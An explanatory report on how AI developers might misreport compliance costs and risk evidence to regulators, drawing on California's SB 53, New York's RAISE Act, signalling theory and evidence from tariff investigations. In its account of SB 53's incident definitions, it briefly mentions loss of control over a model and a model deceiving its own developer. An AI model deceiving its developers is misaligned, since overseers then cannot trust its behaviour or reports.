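# Misreporting by AI developers when their own data is used to judge AI regulation

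## How developers' evidence enters the judgement of AI rules

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence depend on AI developers for much of what they know about it. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind knows what it spends on safety testing, what its tests found and which of its systems have misbehaved. Economists call this private information because the firm has it and the regulator does not. Officials deciding whether a rule is worth having usually get these facts from the companies that would have to obey it.

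Misreporting means giving the officials who judge a rule a false picture, and it is strategic when a firm does so to influence their decision. A developer that wants to avoid a rule can overstate what compliance would cost or understate the harm its products could do. Companies also make honest mistakes and sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, so a wrong or missing figure is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

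### Cost-benefit review

A cost-benefit review is an official comparison of what a rule costs with the harm it prevents. The test is a subtraction:

net benefit = harm prevented − compliance cost

Reviewers express costs and benefits in money where they can, and they discount sums that fall in later years. If the benefits exceed the costs, that counts in favour of the rule. Compliance cost covers only what a firm spends because of the rule, so reviewers have to subtract what it would have spent anyway, known as the business-as-usual baseline. For a rare disaster, the harm prevented is the fall in its probability multiplied by the damage it would do.

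In a hypothetical case, a testing rule would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, a benefit worth $50 million a year. Developers would spend $60 million a year on testing under the rule and $30 million without it, so the compliance cost is $30 million and the rule has a net benefit of $20 million. If the developers report the full $60 million as the compliance cost, the rule appears to have a net cost of $10 million. If they report the cost correctly but put the original risk at 0.5%, and the rule still halves it, the estimated benefit drops to $25 million and the rule appears to have a net cost of $5 million. The reviewer would need the developers' own records to notice either misstatement.

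In the United States, a federal agency that proposes a large rule (roughly, one that affects the economy by $100 million a year or more) also writes the analysis of its likely effects. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, checks the work. The agency then publishes the proposal for public comment, and opponents can challenge the final rule in court, where judges mostly ask whether the agency gave reasons for its choices. A California agency must prepare a standardised assessment for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million, and the state's Department of Finance comments on it. In the EU, the European Commission writes an impact assessment before it proposes major legislation, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the draft.

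These documents range from hundreds of pages of modelling to a few pages of discussion, and agency staff may write the short ones after they have settled on the rule. A false figure probably does the most damage when the analysis is detailed enough to influence the decision. When the analysis has little detail, a developer's general account of the risks may matter more than any number.

An ex ante estimate forecasts a rule's effects before the rule takes effect, often using what firms expect to spend. After the rule has been in force, reviewers can in principle base an ex post estimate on what firms actually spent and what accidents happened.

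Much of the AI law passed so far has not faced a cost-benefit test, because legislatures, unlike agencies, do not have to show that a statute's benefits exceed its costs. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to make safety disclosures. It was shaped by committee hearings and bargaining instead. According to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and moving risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Two industry groups still opposed the bill and three more would oppose it unless legislators amended it further, while Anthropic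 supported it. Firms' views of the burden clearly shaped the law, but nobody had to turn them into a calculation that others could check.

The European Commission assessed the EU's AI Act before proposing it in 2021, but lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, during later negotiations.

Developers' evidence may count for more when AI rules are next revised, because what they report now is likely to become the data for later reviews. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation without freezing the technology. The law directs California's Department of Technology to review recent developments every year and recommend changes to the definitions that determine whom it covers. New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, lets a new state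 office write rules, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Where the cost figures come from

Reviewers have few ways to learn what a rule would cost other than asking the firms. Companies and trade associations send comment letters when an agency publishes a proposal, and a letter can give a total without showing how it was calculated. Trade associations also survey their members and submit the averages, which tend to reflect the members who cared enough to answer. Agencies and their contractors interview firms too. In the US they often interview no more than nine, because a federal agency needs White House clearance before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. All these figures come from company accounts or managers' guesses, and reviewers can rarely tell which.

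Two recent federal initiatives ask firms about the burden more directly. The first came out of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that the plan opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". That September, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request for information on federal rules that hinder AI. It invited companies and the public to name statutes, regulations, guidance and procedures that hold back the development or use of AI, and to describe the activity each one blocks. Comments closed on 27 October 2025. Respondents did not have to attach accounts or estimate the harm that a rule prevents. The request was a reasonable way to find outdated rules, but it collected evidence only about the burden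 of regulation, not its benefits.

The second is the SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the same month. A firm could ask the same White House office to waive or change a federal regulation that stands in the way of an AI product. The waiver would last two years and be renewable. The firm would describe the product's benefits, its risks and its plan for limiting them, and the agency that enforces the regulation would review the application. Cruz says the bill would let firms try new products without being held back by outdated rules. It matters for misreporting because the firm that wants the waiver would write the first account of both the drawbacks of keeping the regulation and the dangers of lifting it.

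The SANDBOX Act remains a contested proposal. A September 2026 report by the Center for American Progress, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, called it an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The proposed CLARITY Act also contains sandbox provisions. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) describes a campaign by civil rights, labour and consumer groups to have the Senate remove them.

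### Where the risk figures come from

Evidence about the risks of AI begins with developers' own tests. Before releasing a model, a developer may check whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether its safeguards hold. The developer then publishes some of the results, often in a risk report, where it assesses the severe harms its models could cause. Incident reports add evidence of what went wrong in practice.

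According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. But a June 2026 executive order made this early access voluntary, so the government's independent testing depends on the developer's consent.

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

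Congress was still working on proposals in autumn 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would put a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

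The binding duties therefore come from the states and from Europe. California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

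A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that these reports are exempt from public-records law, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The public will get anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Economists outside government who want to estimate the benefits of AI rules will have to work from those summaries rather than the reports.

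SB 53's definition of an incident narrows the record further. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An event that harms nobody generally counts only if the model deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Near misses are the natural data for estimating the odds of a disaster that has not happened yet, but a developer can leave most of them out and still comply fully with SB 53. A low incident count therefore does not prove that risk is low, even if every developer follows the law.

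New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version in March 2026, will take effect on 1 January 2027. By mid-November the state had opened registration for large developers and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act's definitions follow California's closely, but its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The reporting provision, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), gives developers 72 hours from when they know enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so they cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion. The state office must also agree to any change in the quarterly schedule for internal-risk summaries. As in California, the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

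Illinois will join on the same day with a law that sets the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the law's requirement for yearly independent audits of compliance. The audits begin in 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law, according to CSIS. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties already apply, but a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one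 way to comply. Its deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Brookings observes that developers submit their safety frameworks privately to EU regulators, whereas California makes developers publish them. The Commission's reviewers should end up better informed than California's, though outsiders in Europe should know less than those in California.

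### Misreporting and honest error

The most obvious way for a developer to mislead a reviewer is to make a false statement, such as telling a regulator that outside experts tested its model before release when they did not. But a developer can also mislead without lying. One way is selective disclosure, as when a developer runs five tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons, gets one worrying result, and publishes only the other four. Another is slanted framing, which presents accurate facts misleadingly. For example, a firm might list its whole safety budget under the heading "work covered by the proposed rule" and let the reader take it for the cost of the rule. A firm may also choose not to measure. If its researchers suspect that a longer test would reveal a dangerous skill, and managers decide against running it, the company can truthfully write that it has no evidence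 of the skill.

An honest error can give a reviewer the same wrong number as deliberate misreporting. For example, a bug in the test software may make a model look weaker than it is, and the developer may publish the score in good faith. The published figure seldom shows whether the error was deliberate. Internal documents can help a reviewer tell, as can evidence that the developer corrected the error quickly. The direction of the errors also helps, since honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth. A run of errors that all favour the firm is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because people tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

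Gaps in what a developer publishes can also have an innocent explanation. Developers argue that some details would help attackers or competitors, and legislators in California and New York have accepted this argument. Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

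The same two laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and impose civil penalties for them. They exempt a statement that was, in the words of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The ban plainly covers the invented outside test, and the exemption protects the honest bug. The ban probably also covers the missing fifth result, if the omission makes the published summary misleading. It is much harder to apply to the test that nobody ran, because SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads it, does not prescribe any particular standards for what developers disclose. Both laws' bans concern risk and a developer's compliance with its own framework, so they do not cover an inflated estimate of what a new rule would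 cost.

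## When a firm gains by misreporting to its regulator

A firm gains by misreporting when it wants a different decision from the one a well-informed reviewer would make and its claims can change the decision. An AI developer can often inflate the cost of a proposed rule without breaking the law, so its temptation to do so depends mainly on what it wants and how officials treat its claims.

### A rule whose cost only the firm knows

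Suppose a proposed rule would prevent $60 million of harm. Its cost is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100 million, and the firm knows the true cost but the reviewer does not. The firm would pay the whole cost and would not benefit from the harm prevented, so it opposes the rule even if the cost is only $5 million. It claims that the cost is more than $60 million, whatever the true amount.

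A reviewer who believes the claim never adopts the rule, so the expected net benefit is 0. A reviewer who ignores the claim can only go by the average cost of 50. This is below the benefit of 60, so the reviewer always adopts the rule, with an expected net benefit of 60 − 50 = 10. A reviewer who knew the true cost would adopt the rule only if that cost was below 60. This happens 60% of the time, with an average cost of 30, so the expected net benefit is 0.6 × (60 − 30) = 18.

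| Reviewer | Decision | Expected net benefit | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim | Never adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the claim | Always adopts | 10 | 50 |
| Knows the true cost | Adopts if the cost is below 60 | 18 | 18 |

The reviewer who ignores the firm does worse than the informed one because of the 40% of cases in which the cost is above 60. The cost in those cases averages 80, so the rule loses an average of 20 in them. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is the difference between 18 and 10.

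An experienced reviewer will expect firms to exaggerate and will ignore the costs they report, which hurts firms whose costs really are high. The reviewer cannot distinguish a firm that truthfully reports a cost of 90 from one that reports 90 when its cost is 5, so the honest firm ends up paying 90 for a rule that prevents only 60 of harm. On average, a firm pays 50 when the reviewer ignores its report and 18 when the reviewer knows its true cost. A firm would therefore commit to honest reporting before it learned its own cost, but would rather lie once it knew the cost was 40.

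The result changes if the reviewer starts out doubtful about the rule. If the harm prevented were worth 40, a reviewer with no information would compare it with the average cost of 50 and never adopt the rule. An informed reviewer would adopt it when the cost was below 40, for an expected net benefit of 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 8. The firm can therefore block the rule by keeping the reviewer ignorant, even if no one believes its figures. This may matter for AI because estimates of the chance of a disaster vary widely. If officials start from a low estimate, a developer can prevent a worthwhile rule just by giving them no useful information.

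It is hard for officials to find out the facts for themselves. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a law-review article on how regulators get information from industry, describes the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt to prove that cigarette makers were adding nicotine. The agency's chemists repeated their tests hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The agency's head, David Kessler, later got much better information from inside the industry.

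### When unchecked claims are worth listening to

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that can be made at no expense and that nobody can check. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studies a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. It found that the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies and that, under certain assumptions, the reports are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired an error in one of the proofs, but the theorem was correct.

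In the example above, the firm opposes the rule whatever it costs, so the reviewer learns nothing from its claims. Now suppose that 40 of the 60 in harm would fall on the firm itself, through lawsuits and lost customers. The firm now wants the rule if it costs less than 40 and opposes it if it costs more. It can tell the reviewer whether the cost is above or below 40, and it has no reason to lie. If the firm says "below 40", the cost averages 20 and the reviewer adopts the rule. If it says "above 40", the cost averages 70, which exceeds the harm prevented, and the reviewer rejects the rule. The expected net benefit is 0.4 × (60 − 20) = 16, compared with 18 if the reviewer knew the true cost. The other 2 is lost when the cost is between 40 and 60, because the firm then opposes a rule that would benefit the public.

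The reviewer cannot get a more exact figure by asking for one. A firm with a cost of 50 would say 70, so the reviewer can infer from a precise number above 40 only that the cost is above 40. If the firm's own share of the harm is below 20, its claims don't affect the decision. With a share of 15, for example, the average cost given the statement "above 15" is 57.5, and the reviewer still adopts the rule.

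Legal liability can make a developer's claims more believable, as well as compensating victims. A developer that would have to pay for the accidents its models cause has less reason to exaggerate the cost of preventing them. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it would bear only a small share of the harm from the worst disasters. Its unchecked claims are therefore probably least reliable when they concern rules meant to prevent such disasters.

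Reviewers also decide matters of degree, such as how soon a rule takes effect. Suppose a developer needs between 0 and 100 weeks to prepare for a rule, with every value equally likely. The reviewer wants to set the deadline at exactly the time needed. The developer wants 10 more weeks as a cushion, but no longer, because its customers are waiting for products that meet the new standard. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the developer can then credibly say only whether it needs less or more than 30 weeks.* The reviewer sets a deadline of 15 weeks if the developer says less and 65 if it says more. A developer that needs exactly 30 weeks would like 40, which is 25 weeks from either deadline, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. If the developer wanted a cushion of only 5 weeks, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, it could not credibly convey anything about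 the time it needs.

*These figures assume that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual deadline and the one it wants.

### Evidence that a firm can withhold but not fake

A reviewer can check some kinds of evidence, such as payroll records or the original logs of a test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which a firm can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started the work on verifiable disclosure in separate 1981 papers and reached a much more hopeful conclusion.

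*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who decides what to tell a buyer, and notes that a regulated firm and its regulator are in a similar position. Suppose a developer tests its model's safeguards and gets a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The regulator relaxes its oversight when it expects a higher score. The developer can publish the true score or say nothing.

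If the regulator assumes that silent developers score 50 on average, every developer with a score above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, and once the regulator realises this, every developer above 25 will publish too. The average for the remaining silent developers falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. The regulator ends up knowing every developer's score because it assumes that any silent developer has the lowest possible score, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". He credited Grossman with essentially the same argument.

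In the earlier example with a cost between 0 and 100, unravelling takes only one step. If firms can prove their costs, every firm with a cost above 60 will. The reviewer then adopts the rule only for the firms that say nothing, so it gets the full 18 and the firm with a cost of 90 avoids a rule that should not apply to it.

Milgrom acknowledged that his result requires the buyer to notice when the salesman is withholding something. A regulator often does not know whether a developer has a test result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not harm their business if released. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

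In the same example, suppose only half of developers have run the safeguards test, and the regulator does not know which. Developers with a score below about 41 then stay silent, because the regulator cannot tell them from those that never ran the test. The untested developers average 50 and the hidden scores average about 21, so the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 41, and no developer with a lower score gains by reporting it. Even if nine out of ten developers have run the test, those with scores below about 24 still stay silent. This also hurts the untested developers, since the regulator rates them below their true average. A developer that expects a bad score can also skip the test and be rated the same as the other silent developers.

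The redactions that California and New York allow may create the same problem, since a reader cannot be sure whether the missing text describes a dangerous technique or an embarrassing result.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. The salesman can then present the most favourable items, and a sensible buyer will assume that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A developer might run 50 tests and fill a short summary with the best 10. Officials who understood this would not be fooled, but they would not know whether the other 40 results were slightly worse or terrible.

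Unravelling works less well for compliance costs than for risks. A developer can prove what it spent on testing last year but not what a future rule will cost. Officials can reasonably be suspicious if a developer refuses to show them its accounts, but they still have to judge whether its forecast is honest, and a forecast is close to cheap talk.

### When a firm understates its costs or stresses danger

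So far the firm has always wanted to avoid the rule, but firms in the same industry often want different things. Coglianese and colleagues point out that anything one firm tells a regulator about its costs or technology also helps the regulator write rules for the others, so the industry does best if every firm keeps quiet. The firms will probably keep quiet if the rule would hurt them all about equally. But a firm with unusually low costs may gain by telling the regulator how cheaply it can control a risk, since its competitors would then have to spend more than it does. Coglianese and colleagues warn that other firms may retaliate against one that talks.

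A firm may even understate its own costs to get a rule that burdens its competitors, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule would cost a large developer 70 but bring it 80 in extra profit by driving away competitors, for a net gain of 10. If the rule prevents harm worth 60, a reviewer who knew the cost would reject it, so the developer claims that it costs only 50. A reviewer who believes the claim adopts a rule that costs 10 more than it is worth, even before counting competitors' costs and customers' losses from weaker competition.

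Large companies have an advantage when much of the cost of regulation is fixed. A yearly audit that costs $2 million is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 4% for one with $50 million. Legislators can weaken the motive to seek this advantage by exempting smaller companies. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 has this effect, so supporting that law was not a good way to burden start-ups. The law could still favour one large developer over another.

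A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that it is understating the rule's costs. Anthropic backed SB 53, for example, but a company that already does most of what a law requires can truthfully say that complying will cost it little. Its executives may also believe that the law will reduce a real danger. A reviewer who suspects a company of understating costs should ask what its smaller competitors would have to spend, because the company has little reason to find out.

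Risk figures can also be biased in either direction. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall drew on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to argue that AI developers may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort evidence of risk. They identified four ways of doing so: influencing which research gets done, controlling who sees the results, influencing how much people trust those results, and avoiding any acknowledgement of the risk. Their argument rests on motives and historical parallels, so it does not establish how often AI developers do these things.

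But a developer also has reasons to make its models sound dangerous. If it announces that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, investors and customers may conclude that the model is extremely capable. The announcement may also build support for restrictions on competitors, such as companies that let anyone download their models. The claim may still be true, and the developer may sincerely intend it as a warning.

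Reviewers can compare what a developer tells different audiences. If it tells investors that its model can replace skilled programmers but tells a regulator that the model is too weak to help a hacker, it should be able to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, since the tasks differ and safeguards may block one of them. If there isn't, at least one of the statements is slanted.

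### Reputation

Developers deal with the same officials repeatedly, so they benefit from a reputation for honesty. In the example with a cost between 0 and 100, a firm pays 18 on average if the reviewer knows the truth and 50 if the reviewer ignores the firm's report. An honest firm that officials believe therefore saves an average of 32 per review compared with a firm they ignore.

A lie saves the firm at most 60, because if the rule would cost it more than that, an honest report would also prevent the rule. Suppose officials always learn the true cost afterwards and never believe the firm again. If the firm expects two more reviews of the same kind, it loses 2 × 32 = 64 by lying, which is more than it can gain. If officials have only a 50% chance of learning the truth, the firm would have to expect four more such reviews for its expected loss to exceed 60.

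Reputation may not restrain AI developers this much. If an exaggerated forecast stops a rule, nobody finds out what the rule would have cost, so exaggeration is hardest to detect when it works. Trade associations can also make the exaggerated claims, which protects their members' reputations. A company that believes the next two years will decide its future may care little about how officials treat it after that.

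Similar laws in different places might discourage developers from misreporting what compliance will cost. New York and Illinois will soon enforce rules that other states could copy. Officials elsewhere could then compare developers' forecasts with actual compliance costs in those two states. A developer that expects this comparison has a stronger reason to forecast honestly.

### How firms' accounts changed during trade investigations

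Strategic misreporting is hard to observe directly because outsiders do not know the truth that a firm is hiding. Accounting researchers have found some of the best evidence in trade disputes. Governments sometimes use tariffs or quotas to protect domestic companies if they find that imports have injured the industry. In the United States, the International Trade Commission investigates requests for this import relief, and profitability is one factor it considers. A company that wants protection therefore gains by looking less profitable.

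*Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) examined the accruals of 23 American companies to test whether they responded to this incentive. Accruals are the part of reported profit that does not come from cash received or paid during the year, and managers have some freedom over them. For example, if managers decide that more customers will fail to pay their bills, or that machinery will wear out sooner, the company reports a lower profit without spending any money.

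Accruals also change for ordinary reasons. A company with growing sales has more unpaid invoices, and one with more machinery records more depreciation. Jones used data from each company's other years to estimate what its accruals would normally be:

expected accruals = a × (1 / total assets) + b × change in revenue + c × property, plant and equipment

Jones divided accruals, the change in revenue and the value of property by the previous year's total assets to make years of different size comparable. The numbers a, b and c differed between companies. The gap between actual and expected accruals measures how far managers used their discretion. If they were making profits look worse, the gap should be negative during the investigation.

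Jones found that in the year the commission completed its investigation, the companies' accruals were lower than the model predicted, by more than chance would plausibly explain. The lower accruals reduced their reported profits.

Jones's method can raise false alarms. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* applies her model to 1,000 companies, each in a randomly chosen year, so there was no particular reason to expect manipulation. A test that should have flagged 5% of them for unusually low accruals flagged 9.4%, possibly because of how it calculated the margin of error. But it also flagged 7.8% for unusually high accruals, so false alarms of this kind would not by themselves make a whole group of companies look less profitable. The model also works badly for companies with extreme results, which is a more serious worry because companies that ask for protection from imports are often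 in trouble.

Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017) partly address this worry in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*. They studied EU companies that accused foreign competitors of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. They too found that the companies reported lower income than expected around the start of an investigation. The effect was larger when the accounting figures directly influenced the size of the tariff.

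Welker gave preliminary estimates of the effect's size in an interview for QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. European investigators compare an industry's profits during the period of alleged injury with its profits in earlier years. Companies' reported profits exceeded what their circumstances explained by about 1% of assets in the earlier years and fell short by about 1% in the injury period. Together, these differences would add about €10 million to the apparent damage for a company with assets of €500 million.

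The most telling result is that, according to Welker, companies made their profits look better rather than worse in the reviews that decide whether to renew a tariff after five years. In those reviews, a company wants to show that the tariff is helping. Financial trouble alone would not explain why the bias changed direction when the incentive did.

These results also support the idea that investors can restrain misreporting to regulators. Godsell and colleagues found that companies understated their income less if they were raising money from investors or lenders. Welker added that the effect was weaker in companies listed on a stock exchange, which have a share price to protect. An AI developer that is raising money is likewise likely to hesitate to call a rule ruinous, because investors may believe it. It has less reason to avoid understating risk, since investors generally like to hear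 that a product is safe.

Godsell and colleagues also found less manipulation when more companies joined the complaint, probably because each company could leave it to the others. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so each has much to gain from influencing the rules and little chance of leaving that to someone else.

None of these companies necessarily lied, because accounting standards leave room for judgement and managers can choose the gloomier of two defensible estimates. Auditors check company accounts, whereas nobody has to check the forecast in a developer's comment letter, so developers have more room to exaggerate than these manufacturers did. But legislators writing an AI law may pay little attention to any one cost figure, and the European evidence suggests that firms distort their numbers more when the outcome depends directly on them. If governments begin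 to decide AI rules by formal cost-benefit tests, developers will have a stronger incentive to misreport the figures those tests use.

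## What past regulations cost compared with what was forecast

The companies in those trade investigations slanted their accounts when they stood to gain from it. If firms slant their forecasts of compliance costs too, rules should turn out cheaper than forecast. Economists have tested this mainly on environmental and workplace-safety rules, by comparing estimates made beforehand with what firms then spent. Most of these studies test forecasts by government agencies, which rely on industry for data but do not have to pay for the rule. The results therefore do not prove that industry always exaggerates, though supporters of stricter rules sometimes cite them as proof.

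### Agencies' forecasts

The best-known comparison is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999). They consulted more than 50 experts and found 25 rules for which a regulator had forecast the cost and someone, usually an independent researcher, had later estimated the actual cost in some detail. Eighteen were US federal rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rest came from California and from other countries. A forecast counted as accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

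| What the regulator forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but its detailed results show only two. The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules and reports 14 overestimates and three underestimates of total cost.

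The figures for unit cost (the cost of removing a ton of pollution, for example) are more balanced than those for total cost, which look like strong evidence of exaggeration. EPA and OSHA together overestimated the unit cost of six rules and underestimated that of another six. State and foreign regulators made most of the other overestimates, forecasting too high a unit cost for six of their seven rules.

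A rule's total cost is the cost of removing each unit of pollution multiplied by the number of units removed. An agency that estimates the unit cost correctly will still overestimate the total cost, and the benefits, if it expects the rule to remove more pollution than it does.

Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install filters that cost $200,000 each, and expects each filter to prevent $300,000 of harm. It forecasts a cost of $20 million, a benefit of $30 million and a net benefit of $10 million. If only 75 factories install filters, the actual cost is $15 million, and critics can say that the agency's cost forecast was a third too high. But the benefit is also lower, at $22.5 million, so the net benefit is only $7.5 million, and the forecast made the rule look better than it was even though it overstated the cost.

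Forecasts of the benefits of regulation often seem to be wrong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarised reviews by the research group Resources for the Future that checked the forecast benefits of 22 regulations or requirements. The forecasts were at least 25% too high in ten cases, about right in six and too low in six.

In a more recent review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules but could judge EPA's forecast of total cost for only three. EPA had probably overestimated the total cost of a rule on paper mills and another on car paint, and had been about right on the early years of the acid-rain programme. It had probably overestimated the unit cost of four rules and underestimated that of two, at least for some of the firms involved. Fraas and colleagues could not say whether EPA's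 forecasts are generally too high or too low.

They did find that EPA mispredicted how firms would comply with 10 of the 13 rules. For the car-paint rule, EPA expected most plants to install expensive equipment to clean their exhaust, but manufacturers mostly changed the paint instead, which EPA had known would be cheaper.

### Industry's forecasts

Fewer studies have tested industry's own figures. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises several. In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes & Bartlett compared forecasts of capital spending under five pollution rules with the actual spending. Industry's forecasts were too high for four of the rules, and EPA's for three. A later study of 17 EPA rules on fuels and vehicles found that most forecasts of price increases were too high, but that EPA's were more accurate than industry's.

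In 1997, the economist Hart Hodges examined 12 rules, focusing on industry's cost forecasts. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. But Harrington and colleagues criticise a version of this work that Hodges wrote with Eban Goodstein for sometimes comparing an early forecast with a later one rather than with actual spending, and for not dealing properly with the business-as-usual baseline.

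California's low-emission vehicle standard is a rare case with an industry forecast, a government forecast and an outcome. In 1994 the state's Air Resources Board expected the technology to add $114 to the cost of a car, while industry expected $788. In a 1998 survey, the board put the actual figure at $83. Industry's forecast was more than nine times that figure, though the board produced the figure itself and had an interest in a low number.

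Overall, industry's cost forecasts seem to be too high more often than agencies' forecasts, and by a larger margin. But they are not always too high, since industry did not overestimate the cost of one of the five rules in the 1980 study.

### Acid rain, vinyl chloride and coke ovens

The US acid-rain programme is the most common example given by people who argue that industry exaggerates costs. In 1990 Congress told power companies to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions to about half the 1980 level. A company needs an allowance for each ton it emits, and can trade allowances or save them. Carol Browner, then head of EPA, testified in 1997 that industry had first projected a price of about $1,500 per allowance and that allowances were selling for less than $100 (quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1998).

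Burtraw (1998), in *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits of the U.S. Acid Rain Program*, explains why comparing the 1997 allowance price with forecast costs is misleading. Emissions limits were due to tighten in 2000, and companies were saving allowances to use over the following decade. The 1997 price should therefore have been the cost of removing a ton in about 2010, discounted to 1997, which reduces it by about two-thirds. A price of about $100 was consistent with an eventual cost of about $300.

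Burtraw considers a 1990 study by the consulting firm ICF, written for EPA, the fairest forecast for comparison. It estimated that removing the last and most expensive ton would eventually cost $579 to $760 in 1995 dollars. By 1998 the best estimate was $291, so the forecast was about 2 to 2.6 times the later estimate, far less than 15 times. Spending in the first two years was closer to the forecast. Fraas and colleagues put it at $700 million to $900 million a year, compared with a forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion.

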